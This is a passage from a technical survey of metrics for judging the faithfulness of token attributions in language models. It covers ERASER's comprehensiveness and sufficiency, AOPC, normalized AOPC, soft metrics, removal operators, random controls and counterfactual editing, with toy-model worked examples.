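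Captum covers Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values, and it lets users group tokens into larger features. Its Integrated Gradients method uses zeros as the reference input if the user doesn't provide one. *Inseq* (2023) introduced a toolkit specifically for text generators. The toolkit builds on Captum and can explain each generated token separately, and its *v0.6.0* release added the option to split the work across several graphics processors. Bau Lab's list of Inseq's methods includes raw attention but not rollout, which users can implement in a few lines of code once the model returns its attention weights.

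The main example in the Inseq documentation runs Integrated Gradients on an English-to-French translation with 300 points on the path and returns the convergence delta. Both settings are worth copying. The parameter "n_steps" sets the number of points. An example in Bau Lab's notes sets it to 5, with a mistaken comment that this generates five tokens. Five points is well below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found they needed.

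## Scoring an attribution by removing words

Researchers have turned the word-removal test into several metrics, which can contradict one another because they compute different things. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared six of them in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one metric ranked LIME's explanation best of four and another ranked it worst.

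### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two of the most widely used metrics. *ERASER* is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output on the full input, usually the probability of the class it predicts, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Then

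$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(T_k),$$

where $x \setminus T_k$ is the input without those tokens and $F(T_k)$ is the output on those tokens alone.

Higher comprehensiveness is better. If the explanation missed words that the model can rely on instead, removing the selected words will barely change the output and the score will be low. Lower sufficiency is better, because a good selection of words should preserve the output without the rest of the text. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident after the supposedly important words are removed, and sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with only those words than with the whole text. Average sufficiency was −0.079 for LIME on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in *ERASER*.

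Both metrics need a removal operator, the rule for taking a token away, such as deleting or masking it. In the toy model, $F = p\,q^3 + 0.6\,r + 0\cdot m$, removing a token sets its number to 0. With all tokens present, the output is 1.6. The table shows the effect of removing only the top-scored token and of keeping only that token.

| Method | Top token | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output on it alone | Sufficiency |
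|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | $q$ | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Shapley values | $r$ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Attention rollout | $m$ | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

Integrated Gradients has the best comprehensiveness and Shapley values have the best sufficiency on the same model and input, because $p$ and $q$ work only together. Removing $q$ eliminates their whole joint contribution of 1, but keeping $q$ alone preserves none of it, so $q$ looks very important when scored by comprehensiveness and useless when scored by sufficiency. Token $r$ contributes 0.6 whether it is removed or kept alone.

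Neither result shows which attribution is more faithful. Integrated Gradients gives $q$ three times the score of $p$, but removing either one lowers the output by 1.0, so the good comprehensiveness score does not support that ratio. Rollout has the same sufficiency as Integrated Gradients, even though rollout's top token has no effect on the model.

The same conflict occurs with real models. On *ERASER*'s film reviews, simple gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention weights (0.142 against 0.129) but worse sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097). Reporting only one of these metrics could therefore determine which method appears better, whether or not that was the intention.

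### Averaging over several removals

The score also depends on $k$. If the evaluator removes two tokens from the toy model instead of one, the output falls to zero for both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, so the test no longer separates them. A score means little without the share of words selected, because comprehensiveness rises and sufficiency falls as that share grows (*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, 2025).

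DeYoung and colleagues first set $k$ to the average number of tokens that people had marked in each dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, they also averaged over several, adapting a method that Samek and colleagues had introduced for images. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For comprehensiveness it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \big[F(x) - F(x \setminus T_k)\big],$$

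where the sum runs over $K$ cut-offs. *ERASER* uses the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Sufficiency has an equivalent average. Removing one, two, three and then all four tokens from the toy model in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowers the output by 1.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.6, so the AOPC is 1.45. Shapley values get 1.35 and rollout gets 0.95.

Small differences between implementations can change the scores. The formula in *ERASER* includes a zeroth step with no tokens selected, so it divides by six, whereas Chan and colleagues divide by five. The zeroth step adds nothing to comprehensiveness, so *ERASER*'s scores are a sixth lower for identical model outputs. Implementations can also differ on short texts. In a 20-token sentence, 1% is a fifth of a token, so the software has to round up or skip the step.

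#### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two similar metrics for image classifiers, which researchers now also use for text. The deletion curve plots the output as the evaluator removes parts of the input, starting with the highest-scored. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-scored parts first. The metrics are the areas under these curves, which are approximately

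$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F(T_k).$$

A lower score is better for deletion, and a higher score is better for insertion. Both tests can also be used when the model's output is not a probability. For example, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies them to models that predict a quantity.

With the same cut-offs, the deletion area equals $F(x)$ minus the AOPC for comprehensiveness. In the toy model, this is 1.6 − 1.45 = 0.15 for Integrated Gradients. Likewise, the insertion area equals $F(x)$ minus the AOPC for sufficiency. Good comprehensiveness and good deletion scores are therefore the same finding, unless they use different cut-offs or removal operators.

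*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion favours attributions concentrated on a few parts of an image, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. The paper argues for deletion because deletion begins near the real input, whereas insertion begins far from it. This argument applies best to the first few removals, because a deletion curve that continues until nothing is left ends where the insertion curve began.

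Generated text needs a single output number for a whole sequence of tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean of their probabilities,

$$F(x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $n$ generated tokens. Without the division by $n$, longer answers would have much smaller outputs. The paper then rescales each curve so that the full input gives 1 and the fully altered input gives 0 for deletion. It also replaces each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value reached so far. The curve can then never rise, which reduces noise but hides any case in which removing a word made the original answer more probable.

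#### Log-odds

The log-odds metric compares probabilities by division instead of subtraction. In the version used by Sanyal and Ren, the evaluator replaces the top 20% of words with zero padding and computes

$$\text{log-odds} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(x_i \setminus T)}{p(x_i)},$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, $T$ holds the top-scored words of each text and $p$ is the probability of the originally predicted class. Lower, meaning more negative, is better. Despite its name, the metric uses a ratio of probabilities, not the odds that the SHAP library recommends as an output scale.

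A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both give a log-odds score of −0.69, although comprehensiveness is 0.45 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The log-odds score also has no lower limit. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.009 instead of 0.09, comprehensiveness rises only from 0.81 to 0.89, but log-odds doubles from −2.3 to −4.6. A few texts on which the probability falls close to zero can therefore dominate the average.

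This difference affected Sanyal and Ren's results for BERT on the SST2 film reviews. Integrated Gradients scored better than GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to SHAP, on comprehensiveness (0.237 against 0.225) but worse on log-odds (−0.670 against −0.686) and sufficiency (0.396 against 0.333).

#### Decision flips and correlations

Some metrics record only whether the predicted class changes. One version removes the highest-ranked token and checks whether the class changes. Another removes tokens in rank order and reports the fraction needed to change the class, where lower is better. Both ignore any change in probability that leaves the class the same. The fraction also depends on which class the model predicts for an empty text. If that class is "positive", removing words from a positive review may never change the prediction, however good the attribution is.

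Correlation metrics remove each token separately and compare the effects with the scores. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, the metric is

$$\text{CORR} = -\rho\big(u_i,\; F(x \setminus \{i\})\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation and higher is better. In the toy model, removing $p$, $q$, $r$ and $m$ separately lowers the output by 1, 1, 0.6 and 0. The correlation is 0.83 for Shapley values, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and almost exactly −1 for rollout. A related metric, monotonicity, adds tokens from the lowest-scored to the highest and correlates the scores with the output along the way.

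Chan and colleagues tested how often each of their six metrics ranked a real attribution above random scores for the same text. They used a BERT classifier and a simpler neural network on three datasets, with 8,000 pairs of attributions for each combination. The table gives the averages for BERT and the average number of model runs needed per IMDB film review.

| Metric | Preferred the real attribution | Model runs |
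|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 193 |
| Fraction needed to change the class | 67.6% | 79 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 193 |
| Class change after one removal | 8.1% | 1 |

These results support using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute. But the test assumes that the real attributions are more faithful than random scores, and even on comprehensiveness, random scores beat or tied with the real attributions almost a quarter of the time. It is therefore safer to average over many texts than to rely on the score for one. The 8.1% is low mainly because removing one token rarely changes the predicted class, so most comparisons end in a tie, which counts as a failure.

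### What a ranking leaves out

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion, insertion, log-odds and decision flips are hard metrics, because each token is either fully present or fully absent. Apart from the correlation metrics, hard metrics use only the rank of each token's attribution score, not its size.

For example, Integrated Gradients with only five points gave scores for the toy model that clearly violated completeness. But their order is still $q$, $r$, $p$, $m$, so every metric based on that order gives the same result as for the exact scores. Completeness therefore still needs to be checked when the comprehensiveness score is good.

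Hard metrics also do not check whether a score should be positive or negative. Suppose one word adds 2 to a model's output, another subtracts 3, and an attribution correctly scores them 2 and −3. Removing the top-ranked token gives a comprehensiveness of 2 if the evaluator ranks tokens by signed score, but −3 if it ranks them by absolute size, as *Tracing the Evidence* does. Rollout has no negative scores, so this choice can affect the results for Integrated Gradients and SHAP but not rollout. A paper comparing the three needs to state which ranking it used.

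### Comparing scores across models

A comprehensiveness score of 0.25 might be close to the best that any attribution could achieve on one model and poor on another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with small models whose correct attributions are known. Each has four inputs, all equal to 1. Two of the models are

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

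Both are simple sums, so the correct score for each input is its coefficient. Removing inputs in the correct order lowers the output of $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives an AOPC of 0.75. The output of $f_2$ falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives an AOPC of 0.90. The attributions are equally faithful, but $f_2$ gets a better AOPC because it relies mostly on one input.

Interactions between inputs matter too. Edin and colleagues' other two models each add 0.7 for the first pair of inputs and 0.3 for the second. One model adds a pair's value if either input is present, while the other adds it only if both are. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal to find the lowest and highest AOPC each model could reach.

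| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, spread over several inputs | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sum, mostly one input | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either member of each pair | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both members of each pair | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible attribution for the model that needs both members (0.65) therefore scores higher than the best possible attribution for the model that needs only one (0.60).

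Normalized AOPC rescales each score by the range that is reachable for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

The paper's algorithm uses the form above, which puts scores between 0 and 1, but an equation in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator instead. For sufficiency, Edin and colleagues use the same average but remove the lowest-scored tokens first, so 0 is the best result.

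Applied to the toy model, whose AOPC can range from 0.90 to 1.45, the method gives these results:

| Metric | Better | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, AOPC | Higher | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| Comprehensiveness, normalized | Higher | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Sufficiency, AOPC | Lower | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Sufficiency, normalized | Lower | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 |

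Integrated Gradients achieves the best possible comprehensiveness, and Shapley values achieve the best possible sufficiency. No ranking can achieve both, because the best comprehensiveness requires $p$ or $q$ at the top and the best sufficiency requires $r$ there. The conflict therefore comes from the model, so a better attribution method could not remove it.

Rescaling a curve by its two endpoints, as *Tracing the Evidence* does, doesn't solve the problem. Edin and colleagues' four models all output 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one, so this rescaling would leave their different ranges unchanged.

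#### Cost and effect on rankings

Finding the exact limits requires searching every order of the $N$ tokens, and 12 tokens have about 479 million orders. These orders share only 4,096 different subsets, so a program could save work by storing the output for each subset, but the number of subsets still doubles with every extra token.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the best $B$ partial orders at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ model runs. A 100-token text with $B = 5$ needs about 50,000 runs, compared with 100 for ordinary AOPC. With BERT on an A100 graphics processor, the search took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. Most of their datasets gave stable limits with $B = 5$, but AG News, a set of news articles, needed $B = 1000$. The results of one search can be reused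 for every attribution method tested on the same model and input.

On short Yelp reviews, the highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared raw AOPC scores across models. They scored twelve publicly available classifiers with eight attribution methods and used Kendall's rank correlation to measure agreement between the rankings before and after normalization. They did not recalculate the eleven studies' results.

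The correlation for model rankings ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 across datasets and metrics, and was only 0.47 for sufficiency on long Yelp reviews. For rankings of attribution methods on the same model, it stayed between 0.81 and 0.99. The eleven studies' conclusions are therefore in doubt, though not refuted.

The stability within a model is unsurprising. On a single input, normalization subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same range, so their order stays the same. It can change only in an average over many inputs, because normalization gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Normalization is therefore usually unnecessary for comparing Integrated Gradients, SHAP and rollout on one model, but it is needed to support a claim that explanations are more faithful for one model than for another.

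### Soft metrics and retained information

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, designed soft metrics to account for the size of the scores and to avoid deleting whole words, which can produce out-of-distribution inputs. The soft metrics randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. If a token's score is $s$, between 0 and 1, each number is kept with probability $s$ in the sufficiency test and $1-s$ in the comprehensiveness test. A token with a score of 0.6 keeps about 60% of its numbers in the first test and 40% in the second.

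Zhao and Aletras measured how often their metrics gave real attributions a better score than random ones. The rate was 52.9% for soft comprehensiveness, compared with 39.4% for the hard version, and 46.2% for soft sufficiency, compared with 34.9%. Guessing would give 50% if there were no ties. Their formulas replace negative changes in probability with zero, which may create ties and partly explain the low rates.

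#### Adapting the metrics to generated text

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft metrics to text generators. A generator spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary, and they found that the probability of one particular token often dropped almost to zero after any alteration. They therefore measure the change in the entire distribution, using the Hellinger distance

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\big(\sqrt{P_v} - \sqrt{Q_v}\big)^2},$$

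where $P_v$ and $Q_v$ are the probabilities of vocabulary item $v$ before and after the alteration. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an alteration makes both 0.5, the distance is about 0.32.

Let $H_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance when embeddings survive in proportion to their scores, $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they survive in inverse proportion, and $H_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. The metrics are

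$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Soft-NS stands for normalized soft sufficiency and Soft-NC for normalized soft comprehensiveness. Higher scores are better for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency, where lower is better.

Unlike a token attribution, the Hellinger distance does not record the direction of a change, so a change that makes the original token more probable can count as much as one that makes it less probable. It also includes changes among words that the attribution was not meant to explain. If an attribution explains why a model predicted "golfing", a shift in probability from "hiking" to "cooking" still affects its Soft-NC score.

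#### The bias towards high scores

An attribution can do well on these metrics without showing which tokens matter, by giving every token a high score. If every token scores 1, the sufficiency test leaves the input unchanged, so Soft-NS is 1, its maximum. The comprehensiveness test erases the whole input, so Soft-NC is also 1, the highest value complete erasure can give.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this bias in practice. They used a version of the soft metrics that keeps or zeroes each token's whole embedding, so the average score determines how many words are kept. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores had a better Soft-NS than Integrated Gradients (0.132 against 0.089), and the two tied on Soft-NC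 at 0.005. Value zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's internal vectors, kept only 8 words and had the lowest Soft-NS (0.032).

This finding also makes earlier results harder to interpret. Zhao and Shan reported the logarithm of the ratio between each method's score and the random score, and treated values below zero as unfaithful. If the random scores kept more words than the method did, a negative value could result from that difference instead of a poor attribution. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) also uses soft metrics without adjusting for the average score.

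Huang and Chan's correction makes every attribution keep the same expected share of tokens, $\pi$. It raises each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $M$ is the number of tokens. The evaluator then computes Soft-NS and Soft-NC with the new scores, and the results are called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. A power below 1 raises scores between 0 and 1, and a power above 1 lowers them. The order of the tokens stays the same.

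In the toy model, the Integrated Gradients scores and the Shapley values both average 0.4, while rollout's scores of 0.08, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 average 0.16. Raising rollout's scores to a power of about 0.476 changes them to 0.30, 0.30, 0.42 and 0.58, which brings their average to $\pi = 0.4$. All three methods now keep 1.6 tokens on average, so rollout no longer scores worse merely because its scores are small.

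Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and report the area under the resulting curve. With 15 random draws at each value, this takes 285 model runs per metric for each output token. On the IMDb reviews, the correction reversed the misleading Soft-NS result, giving Integrated Gradients a better π-Soft-NS area than random scores (0.585 against 0.551). The two remained almost tied on π-Soft-NC (0.410 against 0.412), so Integrated Gradients had no clear advantage overall.

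The comprehensiveness version can still exceed 1, because a partly erased input can change the output more than a fully erased one. With Llama on the question-answering dataset BoolQ, every method had a π-Soft-NC area above 1.5, and so did random scores. The areas on the IMDb and SST2 film reviews were all below 0.45, so a simple average over datasets depends heavily on BoolQ.

An evaluator can also choose whether the model recalculates its attention weights after the alteration. In Huang and Chan's main results it does, so removing one word can change how the model uses the others. Their alternative keeps the attention weights from the original run, so the test mostly measures the loss of the word's own content.

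The correction discards some of the information that soft metrics were meant to use. Two attributions whose scores differ only by a power, such as 0.25 and 0.64 in one and 0.5 and 0.8 in the other, become identical after it. It also can't raise scores of exactly zero, because any positive power of zero is still zero. With the SHAP library's default limit of ten features, for example, a KernelSHAP attribution for a 40-token text can never keep more than a quarter of the tokens. Negative scores must be converted before the test, and taking their absolute values would treat words that count against the output as if they supported it.

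## Choosing how words are removed and testing against chance

Removing words can make the text out-of-distribution, so the model's output may drop because the text is unusual rather than because information was lost. To address this, evaluators can choose a removal method that disrupts the text less, compare each score with the effect of removing random words, or train the model to handle incomplete text.

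### The out-of-distribution objection

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual version of this objection too weak. They argue that when a single trained model's output falls, the cause is clear, because the evaluator replaced some words and the replacement changed the output. Asking what the output would have been if texts with replaced words had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

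People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and Hase and colleagues object that explanations made by removing words may not. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explains its output for "excellent" by replacing the word with the mask token. The score is the output for "excellent" minus the output for a lone mask. No training example contained a mask, so the data did not teach the model what to output for one. That output depends largely on the model's initial weights, the random seed and other training settings. Two training runs could therefore agree on every real word and still give "excellent" different scores. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, because they communicate something other than what people expect. The argument applies equally to comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

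Models lose less accuracy with some removal operators than with others. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with ten random seeds each on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways and measured accuracy.

| Removal operator | What the model receives |
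|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, but no position can attend to the removed tokens |
| Mask token | A placeholder at each removed position |
| Deletion | A shorter text |
| Zero embedding | A vector of zeros at each removed position |
| Marginalizing | Many versions with plausible words in the gaps, whose outputs the evaluator averages |

The attention mask and the mask token preserved accuracy best, and the better of the two beat the third-best operator by up to 5.5 points. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and marginalizing was often more than 10 points behind the best operator. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar the text is to the model, because a plausible filler word can favour another label and lower accuracy even when the text is natural.

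BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict masked words in pretraining, but most text generators did not. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often each operator produces out-of-distribution text for Gemma-2b, a small generator from Google. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable under the model than 99% of 200 original reviews. The table gives the share of such texts for the instruction-tuned version of the model on SST-2. Each column is for the attribution method that chose the tokens to remove, and each figure is an average over removing 10% to 50% of them.

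| Removal operator | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Attention mask | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The mask token, one of the two best operators for BERT, is among the worst here, so an operator that works well for one model can work poorly for another. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned Gemma on the reviews, none of these shares exceeded 2.3%. They cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model insensitive to changes of style. The low shares may therefore mean only that the fine-tuned model has become insensitive to odd text, and its outputs on such text could still be poor evidence of importance.

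### Random controls

A random control applies the same operator to a random set of tokens of the same size. Without one, a raw score can look good even when the attribution does no better than chance. *ICE* compared raw comprehensiveness with random controls in 120 settings, using steps of a model's written reasoning as the units instead of words. A setting passed the raw criterion if comprehensiveness was above 0.5, and the random-control criterion if the chosen steps beat more than 55% of the random selections. The two criteria disagreed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those only the raw score passed. In one case, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the chosen steps beat only 19% of the random selections, because removing almost any steps ruined the answer.

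For words, the test in *ICE* is a form of sufficiency. It keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, applies an operator $o$ to the rest and computes the normalized retention

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(x_o) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its original prediction, $s(x_o)$ is the score after the alteration and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score for an empty text. A value of 1 means that the kept tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty text. The test then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats. *ICE* calls an attribution faithful if its win rate exceeds 60% and anti-faithful if it is below 50%.

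It uses two operators. One deletes the remaining tokens, and the other, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that indicate a label. Infill keeps the text at its original length.

In the paper's worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive and an empty review 0.50. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, while infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. The retention values are

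$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50} = 0.79 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.61-0.50}{0.78-0.50} = 0.39.$$

The same two words from the same attribution therefore preserve 79% of the prediction under one operator and 39% under the other, and the win rate falls from 92% to 68%. *ICE* labels the infill result "weakly faithful", although 68% is above its threshold for "faithful".

Even a win rate of 92% is modest evidence for a single text. The p-value, the probability of doing this well by chance, is (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51. At a win rate of 92%, 4 of the 50 random sets do at least as well, so the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. At 68%, it is 17/51, or 0.33. A five-word review has only ten possible pairs of words, so 50 random draws would repeat many of them.

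#### Results for seven models

The main experiment covers seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English tasks and 500 inputs per task. The table shows the win rates for attention, first under deletion and then under infill.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 → 52.4 | 44.0 → 38.3 | 64.0 → 68.2 | 70.8 → 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 → 45.5 | 50.3 → 49.4 | 66.6 → 65.5 | 57.0 → 51.1 |
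| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 → 52.7 | 71.3 → 91.8 | 86.4 → 42.6 | 56.0 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 → 51.5 | 52.5 → 75.3 | 85.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 → 59.6 | 94.9 → 96.3 | 77.3 → 77.5 | 62.2 → 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 → 56.1 | 83.8 → 89.8 | 71.1 → 67.5 | 51.7 → 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 → 53.9 | 84.6 → 80.5 | 63.7 → 65.5 | 49.4 → 46.7 |

The largest change is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate falls from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill. The win rate for gradients on the same model and task barely changes, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention therefore ranks slightly ahead of gradients with deletion but far behind with infill.

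Most changes are much smaller. In 5 of the 28 settings, the new operator moves the win rate across 55%, the threshold for positive evidence in *ICE*. The direction also varies. On the long IMDB reviews, infill gives the higher win rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review damages it more than replacing the words does.

*ICE* recommends reporting both operators and treating any gap between them as uncertainty. This is sensible, but agreement between them does not prove faithfulness, because both discard 80% of the original text. Infill also fails to restore natural language. Its tokens come from real reviews, but a string such as "gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more grammatical than text with words deleted. The filter blocked no words for AG News, so words that reveal an article's topic could get into the infilled text, although the paper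 estimates that this would be rare.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. On some SST-2 reviews, for example, gradients gave the highest score to the opening "a" and ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous". Nine of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%, which is not clear evidence that the attributions are worse than chance, because the confidence intervals that *ICE* reports for comparable results extend about five points either way. GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI are a much clearer failure, with a win rate of 29.5%.

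Other choices, such as the prompt's wording, can matter as much as the operator. When *ICE* reworded GPT-2's prompt for SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. In a smaller test of 100 reviews, the win rate was 59.8% when words were deleted but about 13% when they were replaced with unknown-word or padding tokens. The attributions came from the same method, so the operator probably caused the drop, and a random control does not fix a test whose operator breaks the model.

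#### Which methods the results cover

The experiment on the seven models used plain gradients and attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. It did not include attention rollout, SHAP or Integrated Gradients, so its win rates don't apply to them.

*ICE* tested Integrated Gradients on BERT, with five datasets and 100 random controls per input. The method significantly beat chance on 0% of inputs in every dataset, while LIME reached 11.4% on SST-2 and plain gradients reached 57.4% on IMDB. However, a method could beat chance on average and still get 0% on this test. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. *ICE* also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits false positives when many inputs are tested at once. At the level it uses, none of 500 inputs counts as significant unless at least 50 do. The results therefore give no support to Integrated Gradients,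 but they do not show that it is no better than random.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) audited decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without generating text. On e-SNLI, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness for a model with 0.8 billion parameters was 0.658 when words were deleted and 0.584 when a mask string replaced them.

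The change looks larger when KernelSHAP is compared with the random control. KernelSHAP's raw comprehensiveness fell by only 11%, but the control's rose from 0.195 to 0.297, so KernelSHAP's lead over chance shrank by 38%, from 0.463 to 0.287. The control's score also rose in the audit's three other combinations of dataset and question type, as one would expect if the mask string disturbs the model wherever it appears. The audit used only 100 inputs for this comparison, but the result shows why a paper should report the control's score for each operator.

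Random controls also cannot correct for all the damage from deleting words, because attribution methods select different kinds of words. A random set of the same size controls for how many words are missing, but not for how unusual the remaining text is. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results, deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest produced out-of-distribution text 81.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for gradient norms.

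### Replacing words with counterfactual text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh try to avoid strange text by rewriting the selected words. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps so that a text fits a given label. The test has four steps:

1. The model under test classifies a text, and an attribution ranks the tokens by how much they favoured the chosen label over the runner-up.
2. The evaluator masks the top 10% of the tokens.
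3. The editor fills the gaps with words that suit the runner-up label.
4. If the prediction does not change, the evaluator masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%.

The score is the average percentage of tokens masked, and lower is better. If an attribution finds the words the model relies on, the editor should need to change fewer words. In the comparisons above, at most 1.7% of the SST-2 texts rewritten by the smallest editor, Pythia-1.4B, were out of distribution, even for the instruction-tuned model. The table gives the test scores with that editor.

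| Attribution | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP scored close to random, while the simpler methods did clearly better on the fine-tuned model. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran Integrated Gradients with only five points on the path, so its poor result could come from a bad approximation. The 50% limit also leaves little room between the score of a random ranking and the worst possible score.

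This test measures whether fluent changes to the selected words can change the deployed model's answer. It doesn't measure what the model would do without those words, because the editor adds evidence for the other answer. The editor may also have learned the same shortcuts as the model, in which case it could flip the prediction by inserting a word that triggers one, whether or not the original word mattered.

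### Training on incomplete text

Deletion, infill and counterfactual text do not change the model, so the results describe the deployed model, including its reactions to unusual inputs. Other researchers train a model until incomplete text is no longer unusual for it. Whether their results still describe the deployed model depends on which model they train and when.

#### Retraining after removal

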